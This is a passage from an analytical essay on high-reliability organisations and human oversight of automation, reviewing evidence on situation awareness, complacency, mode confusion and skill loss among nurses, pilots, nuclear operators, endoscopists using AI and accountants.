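This supports Levinthal and Rerup fairly well. The veterans' solution was an existing routine borrowed from another setting, and much of the crews' everyday alertness was also routine, because they compare sources as a matter of course. When one navigator picked up a signal that looked like a small flock of large birds, for example, the crew looked out of the canopy and checked with ground radar before deciding what to do. The economist Sidney Winter describes moths that hear bats and nothing else. They dodge bats very efficiently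 but do not detect a rolled-up newspaper and are killed by it. Crews with only the alarm panel and its checklists would similarly handle the dangers these cover and tend to miss others.

But the carrier landing and the suspicion of the alarm panel came from experience of many different situations, some of it the crews' own and some from colleagues' stories, rather than from the procedures. The exercise is weak evidence, since it compared only two crews in one simulated emergency, and they may have differed in talent as well as flying hours. The researchers also chose this wing of the air force because it already had a reputation for reliability.

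### Measuring it with nurses

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, tried to get beyond cases by turning the five processes into a questionnaire for hospital nurses. It has nine statements about what the nurses on a unit do together, which each nurse rates from 1 to 7. In shortened form, they include these:

| Process | What nurses rated |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | At handover, we discuss what to look out for |
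| Reluctance to simplify | We discuss other ways of doing our normal work |
| Sensitivity to operations | We have a good "map" of each other's skills |
| Commitment to resilience | We talk about mistakes and how to learn from them |
| Deference to expertise | In a patient crisis, we quickly pool our expertise |

Between December 2003 and June 2004, 1,685 nurses, about half of those asked, answered the survey. They worked in 125 units of 13 American Catholic hospitals. The unit a nurse worked on accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in scores. That is a respectable figure for this kind of survey, and it suggests the scale measures something about groups as well as individual nurses. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and fewer patient falls over the next six months, though only 94 units supplied those records.

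A follow-up covered 78 units in ten of the hospitals. The units had reported about 12 medication errors each over the six months. The coefficient estimated in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) implies that a unit scoring one standard deviation higher on the scale would report about 11% fewer errors, or a little over one fewer. This estimate adjusts for the unit's size and type, staffing and the nurses' experience. Without those adjustments, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

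The link was stronger in units that kept most of their patients on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a particular kind of patient. Among units with high scores, those that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors than those that didn't. This is further evidence that routine doesn't necessarily undermine mindfulness. Vogus and Sutcliffe suggest that a standard plan clarifies who is responsible for what, which helps nurses see when something is going wrong.

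Reported errors are an unreliable measure, however, since a unit may report few because it makes few or because its nurses keep quiet. Psych Safety notes that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld themselves cited Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because people there were more open about them. It is therefore hard to treat frequent reporting as a sign of mindfulness and infrequent reporting as a benefit of it. Vogus and Sutcliffe reply that higher scores also went with fewer falls, and that nurse managers gave lower ratings to units that reported many errors. These are fair points, but Vogus and Sutcliffe also cite earlier research in which reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. In their own model, units that trusted their managers more reported more errors, other things being equal, as Edmondson's finding would suggest.

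The scale is less useful for assessing premise 2 than it appears. The statements under sensitivity to operations cover whether nurses know one another's skills, but not how they learn what is happening to their patients. All nine statements also behave statistically as a single measure, so the results cannot show which process produced the benefit. The survey covered only registered nurses and had no comparison group that followed patients from a screen elsewhere.

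### Objections to the theory

The most damaging criticism is that the theory is circular. If researchers call an organisation mindful because it rarely fails, they cannot then use its mindfulness to explain why it rarely fails. *Managing the Unexpected* comes close to this reasoning. It lists wildland firefighting crews among high-reliability organisations, although its main example of poor organising is a fire that such a crew lost. It then adds that "the better of these organizations rarely fail". The nursing scale is the best reply so far. Nurses described their behaviour before the errors and falls happened, so a unit could have scored well and still had many of them afterwards.

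Another objection, which Roberts concedes, is that researchers began with organisations they already admired. Adding failures such as Cerro Grande helps only a little, because almost any disaster looks full of ignored warnings once people know how it ended. It would be better to compare them with planned burns that ended without incident even though crews were just as tired and ratings just as sloppy. Vogus and Sutcliffe partly answer the objection, because they studied a convenience sample of hospitals rather than hospitals chosen for their excellence. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the research, asks whether the ideal of such an organisation is "more chimera than reality". Vogus and Sutcliffe's survey of nurses can't settle that question for rare catastrophes, because medication errors are common and usually small.

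Critics also complain that the theory makes speaking up sound too easy. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that the research simplifies processes that undermine its own recommendations. *Managing the Unexpected* does discuss fear, but it faults those who stay silent: "People who refuse to speak up out of fear undermine the system." A temporary dispatcher who commits twenty firefighters at three in the morning without permission may be right and still lose the job. The same passage also faults managers who ignore what happens between people, and the follow-up survey found that mindful behaviour did less good where nurses distrusted their manager. The theory therefore addresses power, but mostly by relying on good leaders to make speaking up safe, so it offers less to staff whose leaders do not want to hear them.

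### First-hand contact or good information

The people listening on the carrier's communications net could not see the engines, but they heard the settings and could still catch a wrong number. A Tornado's navigator also works mostly through instruments. So premise 2 is false if it means that everyone who keeps watch must be in direct contact with the process.

The claim is more plausible when applied to the group. The listeners were useful because experience had taught them what a normal landing sounded like, and because the settings came from people standing at the engines. The veteran Tornado crews could learn about melted sensors from a story, but somebody had to be in the aircraft where the sensors first melted. An organisation can rely on such stories for some time after a machine takes over the work, but they will be less help when the new machine fails in a way that the old one never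 did.

The information also has to be of the right kind. More data from the Tornado's alarm panel would not have helped the crew, because the panel was wrong. They needed a way to check it that did not rely on the same sensors. The complexity rating at Cerro Grande left out most of what mattered. When Gleason came back to the slope at six on Friday morning, he could see that the fire was moving faster than expected. In principle, a camera could have shown the dispatcher the same thing, but somebody would have had to decide beforehand to install one and point it at that edge of the fire. A person on the spot can notice things that nobody planned to monitor. The case of the nuclear operator is harder still, because he could not explain why he moved to the reactor displays.

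None of these cases compares groups that had equally good information and differed only in their contact with the work, so the evidence for premise 2 is suggestive at best. It supports a weaker version, in which a mindful group needs some members who have done the work themselves and at least one way to check the process without relying on the automation. A highly automated organisation could have both, but it would have to pay deliberately for what the operators who came in early at the chemical plant provided for nothing.

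## How supervising a machine reduces situation awareness

According to the first half of premise 3, people who supervise machines lose situation awareness, even though they are still in the control room with the readings in front of them. One might expect them to notice more than people who run a plant by hand, because their screens show what the old gauges showed and they have more time to look when they have no valves to adjust.

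### Endsley's three levels

Most researchers use the American engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Suppose the cooling line at the chemical plant is clogging again, and the screen shows the valve's position as well as the temperature. At level 1, perception, the operator sees that the valve is 70% open. At level 2, comprehension, she realises that yesterday it held the same temperature when half open, so something must be restricting the flow. At level 3, projection, she expects the valve to reach its limit before the end of the shift. Each level builds on the one before, and an operator can easily stop at level 1.

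Researchers usually measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also developed. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how far open the valve is, whether the flow is normal for this temperature and what the controller will do next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record and restarts the exercise. Because the questions come before anything has gone wrong, the researcher doesn't have to infer a lack of awareness from a bad outcome.

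SAGAT tests memory, though, and an operator who can't recall a reading may still know where to find it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time how long operators take to answer. SAGAT also needs a simulator, because researchers have to freeze the task to ask their questions. They couldn't have done this on Air France 447, the airliner that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

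### Bainbridge's ironies as an argument

Bainbridge called her paper *Ironies of Automation* because she thought that attempts to remove the operator made the operator more important. In her account, designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that cannot be automated. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to suit human abilities. Operators also acquire the new duties of watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

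Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps. She thought that people therefore could not monitor a plant themselves and that it needed an automatic alarm. But someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not watch a system closely when it has run acceptably for a long time.

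Checking the computer's decisions is also hard. The computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to rely on that judgement to decide which results to reject. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

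Automation also leaves the operator with the duty to take over, which only someone already controlling the process could do properly. An operator who has only been watching lacks the feel for the process that the manual operators came in early to get, and has to act quickly on very little information, probably when the process is behaving strangely.

This is a powerful argument, but the paper is only a few pages long and relies on other people's data. A control room also gives operators more to watch than a clock hand does. And Bainbridge conceded in a parenthesis that operators working by hand may be equally poor at noticing changes in variables they aren't using. Medical evidence supports her on this. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of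 a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Those radiologists were doing the work themselves, so manual work may direct attention to the variables in use more than it increases attention overall.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which also depend on the human variability that Reason defended. Bainbridge had noticed one case, in which a company trains operators to follow instructions and then relies on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

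She lumps together several ways of losing track of a process. A passive operator looks at the right screen but doesn't think much about it. A complacent operator trusts the machine and looks elsewhere. An operator with mode confusion may be looking and thinking hard, but is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

### Passive monitoring

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested passive monitoring with a navigation task. People chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. At the lowest level of automation, participants decided alone. At intermediate levels, the program advised them, acted with their consent, or acted unless they objected. At the highest level, it decided everything. The program then failed, and participants had to choose routes themselves.

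People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Their comprehension declined, but their perception did not. They had seen the numbers but understood less well what these meant for the route. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. This fits a familiar finding that people remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it.

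Choosing routes in a laboratory is very different from running a reactor, but there is some evidence from professionals. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, Hancock (2014) had twelve professional pilots fly a simulation with three jobs. They always tracked a moving symbol and monitored the aircraft's systems by hand. The third job was to identify a target, select a weapon and release it, and the computer did none, part or all of this. The pilots responded faster in the monitoring job when the computer did part of the targeting than when it did all of it, even though full automation left them with the least to do. With twelve pilots this is only suggestive, but it counts against the assumption that people use the time a machine frees to watch more carefully.

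Other results suggest the opposite. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley herself, with David Kaber, found that awareness tended to rise with automation in a dynamic control task. A capable machine frees some attention, which people with nothing else to do may use to understand the situation.

People also seem to take a while to fall out of the loop, though they can miss much of what the machine does before their manual performance suffers. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 young adults a flight simulation in which they tracked a target, monitored gauges and managed fuel. For most of them, one task switched to automatic for ten minutes and then back to manual, four times. Their manual performance afterwards was no worse. The automated task also included small deviations,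 such as a target that drifted slowly, and participants were later asked how many they had noticed. They reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management.

### Complacency

The same 1992 report contains an early version of the best-known experiment on complacency. The experiment's hypothesis drew on the work of Ellen Langer, the psychologist from whom Weick and his colleagues took the idea of mindfulness. Langer described a "premature cognitive commitment", a view that people form when they first meet something and strengthen each time they meet it again in the same form. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that a machine would encourage such a commitment if it always performed equally well, but not if its performance kept changing.

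Another 24 adults tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute period. The program corrected most of them, and the participant was supposed to catch the rest. The program was highly reliable for some participants, correcting 14 of the 16 faults in every period, and poor for others, correcting 9. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

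Participants whose program alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with a constant program caught far fewer. The gap appeared early and grew over two hours. The experimenters switched the program off for the last twenty minutes. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the alternating group, although both had done the task equally well by hand in training.

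Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the full study, with 40 participants. After about twenty minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. This is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's explanation that people miss faults because monitoring is boring, since these participants missed faults when they were busy with other tasks and neglected the automated gauges.

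Oddly, in the 1992 version it made no difference whether the constant program missed two faults in ten minutes or seven. If people had been judging how far to trust the program, those with the worse one should have checked more. Instead, they seem to have formed a view of it early and kept that view, much as Langer would predict.

The instructions may partly explain why participants checked the gauges so little overall. The experimenters told participants that the gauges were automated and that they should therefore concentrate on tracking and fuel, but added that the program was not completely reliable and needed supervision. A participant who neglected the gauges was partly doing as instructed. This can't explain the difference between the groups, since all of them heard the same thing. Real operators get similar instructions, because a company that automates a task usually wants its staff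 to work on something else.

The failure rates are also unrealistically high. No nuclear plant would use a program that missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with a program that was 99% reliable, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. But testing this properly would mean paying people to monitor a machine for weeks in which nothing went wrong.

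### Mode confusion

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. Endsley lists it as a possible case of mode confusion. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. They used the same knob to set both, and the autopilot's mode determined which one they were setting. At an airliner's approach speed a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 850 feet a minute, so if this is what happened, they came down about four times as fast as they intended.

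The autopilot did exactly what its settings required. The pilots could have been working hard on the approach, neither bored nor too trusting, and still have been mistaken about one setting. Telling such a crew to be more vigilant would not help much, since they would still interpret what they saw according to that mistaken belief.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, focuses on cockpit displays. He thinks they should show the crew the automation's current state, its target, whether it can reach that target and whether it is near its limits. They should also make clear whether the data are valid and how to intervene. Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

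Most of the evidence on mode confusion comes from accidents. These show that it can kill people but not how common it is, because a crew that picks the wrong mode and notices within seconds usually leaves no record.

### Combining the experiments

Single experiments on this subject are small and disagree with one another. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation will improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues sum up the effect as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation).

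The experiments had measured such different things, from reaction times to diagnostic accuracy, that the team compared rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and again by how well people performed. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which looks at each pair of conditions. It counts the pairs in which the more automated condition ranked higher, subtracts those in which it ranked lower, and divides by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. These were the averages:

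| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improves performance in normal running and worsens it after a failure, though the gain is clearer than the loss. The evidence that it also reduces situation awareness is weaker than commonly believed. Five of the eleven experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose.

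Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. A half-second delay and a wrecked aircraft could both produce −1. The team treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, so small experiments would tend to show no effect. Each experiment counted equally, however many people took part.

The most quoted finding concerns the step from a machine that interprets information to one that also chooses or recommends what to do. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the average tau for manual performance after a failure was −0.90. Judging by the results for individual experiments, however, only two of the six can have contributed to that figure, and both came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's own authors. The finding suggests that designers should automate the analysis and leave the choice of action to people. This is plausible and fits what Endsley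 and Kiris found about active processing, but two experiments from one group are too little evidence on which to base a cockpit design.

### Licensed crews in a realistic control room

Nearly all of these experiments were done with students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had worked on full-scale nuclear simulators, doubted that the results applied to professionals. They gave a 2018 talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

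In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported on licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear simulator. The study compared a manual version of the procedures with three degrees of computer support. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will have lower awareness, lower workload and more trouble when something fails. Instead, the crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the other effects did not appear.

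Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The computer never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and a working computer might well help a crew to deal with that.
- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An experienced operator could answer from general knowledge of the plant, without knowing whether a particular valve was open at that moment.
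- The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did get worse with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- Nobody measured performance in normal running, so there was nothing to trade off against failure.

The criticism of the measure seems the most damaging, because Jamieson and Skraaning's most striking result depends on that measure. Having too few crews could explain why an expected difference did not appear, but it doesn't explain well why awareness rose. The operators' ratings are harder to judge, because they may reflect something real that the operators noticed about themselves, or just the belief, held by most people in their trade, that automation puts operators out of the loop.

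The point about the valve is weaker than it first looks. In Bainbridge's plant, the cooling line clogs while the controller works perfectly, which is the sort of failure she worried about most. An operator who loses track of the process is in trouble whichever part has broken. Skraaning and Jamieson made a similar argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation incidents to challenge narrow definitions of failure. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, prefers to let several definitions coexist. That is sensible for a broad field, but researchers who define failure differently can keep reporting opposite results indefinitely.

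Jamieson and Skraaning took a stronger position in another reply, this one to Kaber. They share Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they doubt that anyone can predict behaviour in a complex system from experiments on a simple one. If they are right, most of the laboratory evidence for premise 3 is of little use for drawing conclusions about nuclear plants. But that evidence would also be of little use against premise 3, and they would have to rely on their own simulator as a substitute for a real plant.

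*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, also found benefits from automation, in railway signalling. As automation increased, workload fell in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This consistency is a considerable benefit for a railway that has to rely on every signaller. Late trains are a different test from a failed signalling computer, though, so the experiment supports the first half of the lumberjack effect, that automation helps while it works, more than it contradicts the second, that more automation makes failures harder to handle.

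Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few professionals, and they regard it as an open question whether the findings apply to real workplaces. That question may stay open for some time because licensed crews are scarce and full simulators are expensive. As a compromise, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks. These experiments had enough participants for statistical analysis, but the participants were not experts.

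### Whether the labels explain anything

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the concepts themselves. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), they used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea presented as science. Suppose a crew misses a warning and an investigator concludes that they were complacent. The investigator's evidence for complacency is the missed warning itself, so the term only renames the event without breaking it down into anything measurable.

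"Loss of situation awareness" is open to the same criticism. After an accident, the investigator knows what mattered and the crew evidently did not, and calling this gap a loss of awareness adds no information. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that such concepts are almost impossible to refute and that people apply them far beyond the situations they came from. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

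This is much the same as the charge that collective mindfulness is circular, and it is a fair criticism of many accident reports. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered it in 2008, arguing that situation awareness differs from performance, that researchers can measure the two separately, and that theories about situation awareness make falsifiable predictions.

Those who say situation awareness can be tested have the stronger argument, at least in the laboratory. SAGAT scores are taken before the failure and decision times after it, so it was possible for Endsley and Kiris to find no connection between the two. The experiments in which awareness rose with automation don't fit the theory, but they show that results can contradict it.

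The evidence for complacency is weaker. In the 1992 experiment, the evidence that people were complacent was that they missed faults, which is the kind of inference Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. The prediction about constant and variable reliability was testable and came true, but it doesn't show what the participants were thinking. They may have trusted the program too much, or they may have reasonably decided that the other two tasks needed more attention.

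To call someone complacent, a researcher needs to know how often that person checks the machine and how often they should, given how likely it is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. Eye-tracking can measure how often they check, but the researcher has to calculate how often they should, which most accident investigators never attempt.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention. It reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. If so, the word "complacency" is misleading, because it suggests a fault of character that a manager could correct with a reprimand.

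### People who supervise newer systems

Drivers with no special training now face this problem in partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, undertook a meta-analysis because findings still conflicted thirty years after the first complacency experiments. Some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road with the system on, and others had not. Some had found workload much like that of ordinary driving.

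Tan and colleagues consider a machine that gradually becomes less reliable without signalling it, a kind of failure that the older experiments mostly left out. In the classic design, the machine either catches a fault, misses it, or stops altogether. Here the supervisor has to work out that the machine is getting worse from a few scattered errors while carrying on with the task. This resembles the clogging cooling line, except that the machine itself deteriorates. AI models seem likely to fail in this way, because an answer from a model that has started to go wrong usually looks as confident as any other.

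Shin describes a different problem with AI, although the experiments tested the models and not the people who supervise them. When Shin asked models for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, they often left out a life-threatening finding that appeared in the same description. The four models mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, but did so almost every time when asked for everything significant. These models are now out of date, and one leading model in the wider study did report dangers nobody had asked about. Still, a doctor who reads such an assessment carefully could answer every question about it correctly and not know that the patient has a collapsed lung. Passive monitoring and complacency do not describe this doctor's situation very well.

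Shin also cites an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation complacency is ordinary reliance on advice, and would appear if a person did the machine's job.

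So far this newer work has not changed the conclusions much. It adds failures that are harder to see, but the evidence still comes mainly from short tasks in which something goes wrong within the hour. On the first half of premise 3, it is reasonable to believe that supervising a machine often leaves people with a poorer understanding of the process, particularly if they have other work and the machine also chooses the actions. Nobody has yet measured this loss well enough among experienced crews in realistic control rooms to know how large it is.

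## How skill fades when the machine does the work

An operator who has lost track of a clogging cooling line can recover quickly by looking at the valve again, if she still knows what its position means. According to the second half of premise 3, people eventually lose that knowledge too, because a machine now does the work that kept it fresh. Researchers call this loss deskilling.

After an accident, deskilling is hard to tell from inattention, because either way the crew failed to do something they should have done. In slides on airline accidents, NASA distinguishes loss of situational awareness from skills that had atrophied and skills that pilots had never really learned. An inattentive operator may be alert again within a minute if something catches her eye. If she has lost a skill over months or years, she needs practice. If she never had it, she needs to be taught from the beginning,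 and she may not know she lacks it. Many of the residents in Beane's study of robotic surgery had never acquired the skill.

### What airline pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation.

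The study tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Another 747 pilot sat beside them and did what they asked, but did not offer advice or point out problems.

The 16 pilots' hand control held up well, although only two said that they at least sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. During the arrival, they strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without these aids and 8% with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as a little rusty.

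Navigation was much worse. A flight management computer normally stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from each point to the next. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, which none of them practised at work.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
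| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one got through all three phases without a significant navigation error.

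The experimenters also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. These pilots were good at noticing discrepancies, but many were poor at interpreting them, and collective mindfulness requires both skills.

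It is less certain that the pilots had forgotten anything. Casner and colleagues did not test them before they moved to automated aircraft, or compare them with pilots who still navigated by beacon. The researchers inferred a loss from the pilots' reports of thorough early training. The test was also harder than a real flight because the second pilot stayed silent, when a real colleague would probably have caught some of the errors.

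An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do that work themselves. If so, supervising a machine need not erode skill, as long as the supervisor keeps working through the problem alongside it. But the study had 16 pilots and the result is a correlation, so it is equally possible that some pilots were less careful, both on the day and in general.

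### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Researchers can observe the same doctors performing colonoscopies with and without AI. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI program marks possible growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

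Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 performed with the AI off in the three months after. This six-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

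This was an observational before-and-after study without a comparison group of centres that never had AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be lower on a second measurement.

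Another of their figures gives some reason to think that a change in the patients may explain the results. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have become worse at working without it.

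Three months is also a very short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. They make this argument to rule out other changes over time, but it also counts against deskilling. They think that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like inattention than lost ability. An endoscopist used to waiting for a marker on the screen might look less carefully on a day without one, and be back to normal after a week.

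A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. It covered three years at a hospital in Yokohama that had AI in half of its endoscopy units, and compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. In the colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the study, notes that it covered only one hospital, left out beginners and had developers of the AI on its team.

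*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, perhaps because the AI draws attention to trivial growths. This would be a serious problem, but it concerns what doctors miss while using the AI and isn't evidence that they have lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, who have since called it "hypothesis-generating". That seems about right, since the evidence justifies a proper trial but does not establish that experienced doctors lose the ability to find adenomas.

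### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

A firm that removed its automation offers a clearer case of lost skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first reported the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and give a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm, which they call AccComp, is in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 it introduced a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the figure in its tax return, so an accountant has to track the difference for years.

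The program calculated the depreciation, kept up with changes in the law and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports but now rarely did. When it did, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested. The program could provide explanations of its calculations, but the accountants hardly ever looked at them.

In 2015 managers replaced the old fixed-asset program with a general accounting system to put the whole company on one platform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a task the old program had always done. One accountant admitted that "we kind of didn't even know" that someone had to do it. Not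 knowing that a step exists is worse than forgetting how to do it, because people who know they have forgotten can look it up.

AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but that person left soon after the decision to drop the program. The company had to bring in consultants from the program's supplier. The remaining accountants slowly rebuilt their skills by studying old client files, working backwards from the program's spreadsheets and taking training courses, which managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

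Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. The program made the work easier, so the accountants paid less attention to it and their knowledge faded. This made manual work harder and gave them more reason to rely on the program. Managers saw good results and did not insist on training.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand. Two of the accountants joined at around the time the program arrived and never learned the difficult cases as thoroughly as an older colleague. The team's apparent loss of skill was therefore partly due to newer members never having fully learned the work, much as Bainbridge had feared for the second generation of plant operators.

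### Why the loss stays hidden

While AccComp's program was running, managers had no reason to suspect a problem. The reports were correct, the tax office was satisfied and the accountants had time for other work. As Weick pointed out, reliability is a non-event, and the record looks just as uneventful when staff can no longer do the job without the program.

The figures that managers usually collect do not help them detect fading skill, because those figures measure the person and the machine together. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) notes that companies normally judge automation by cost per transaction, processing time and error rates. All three can improve while the staff forget how to do the work.

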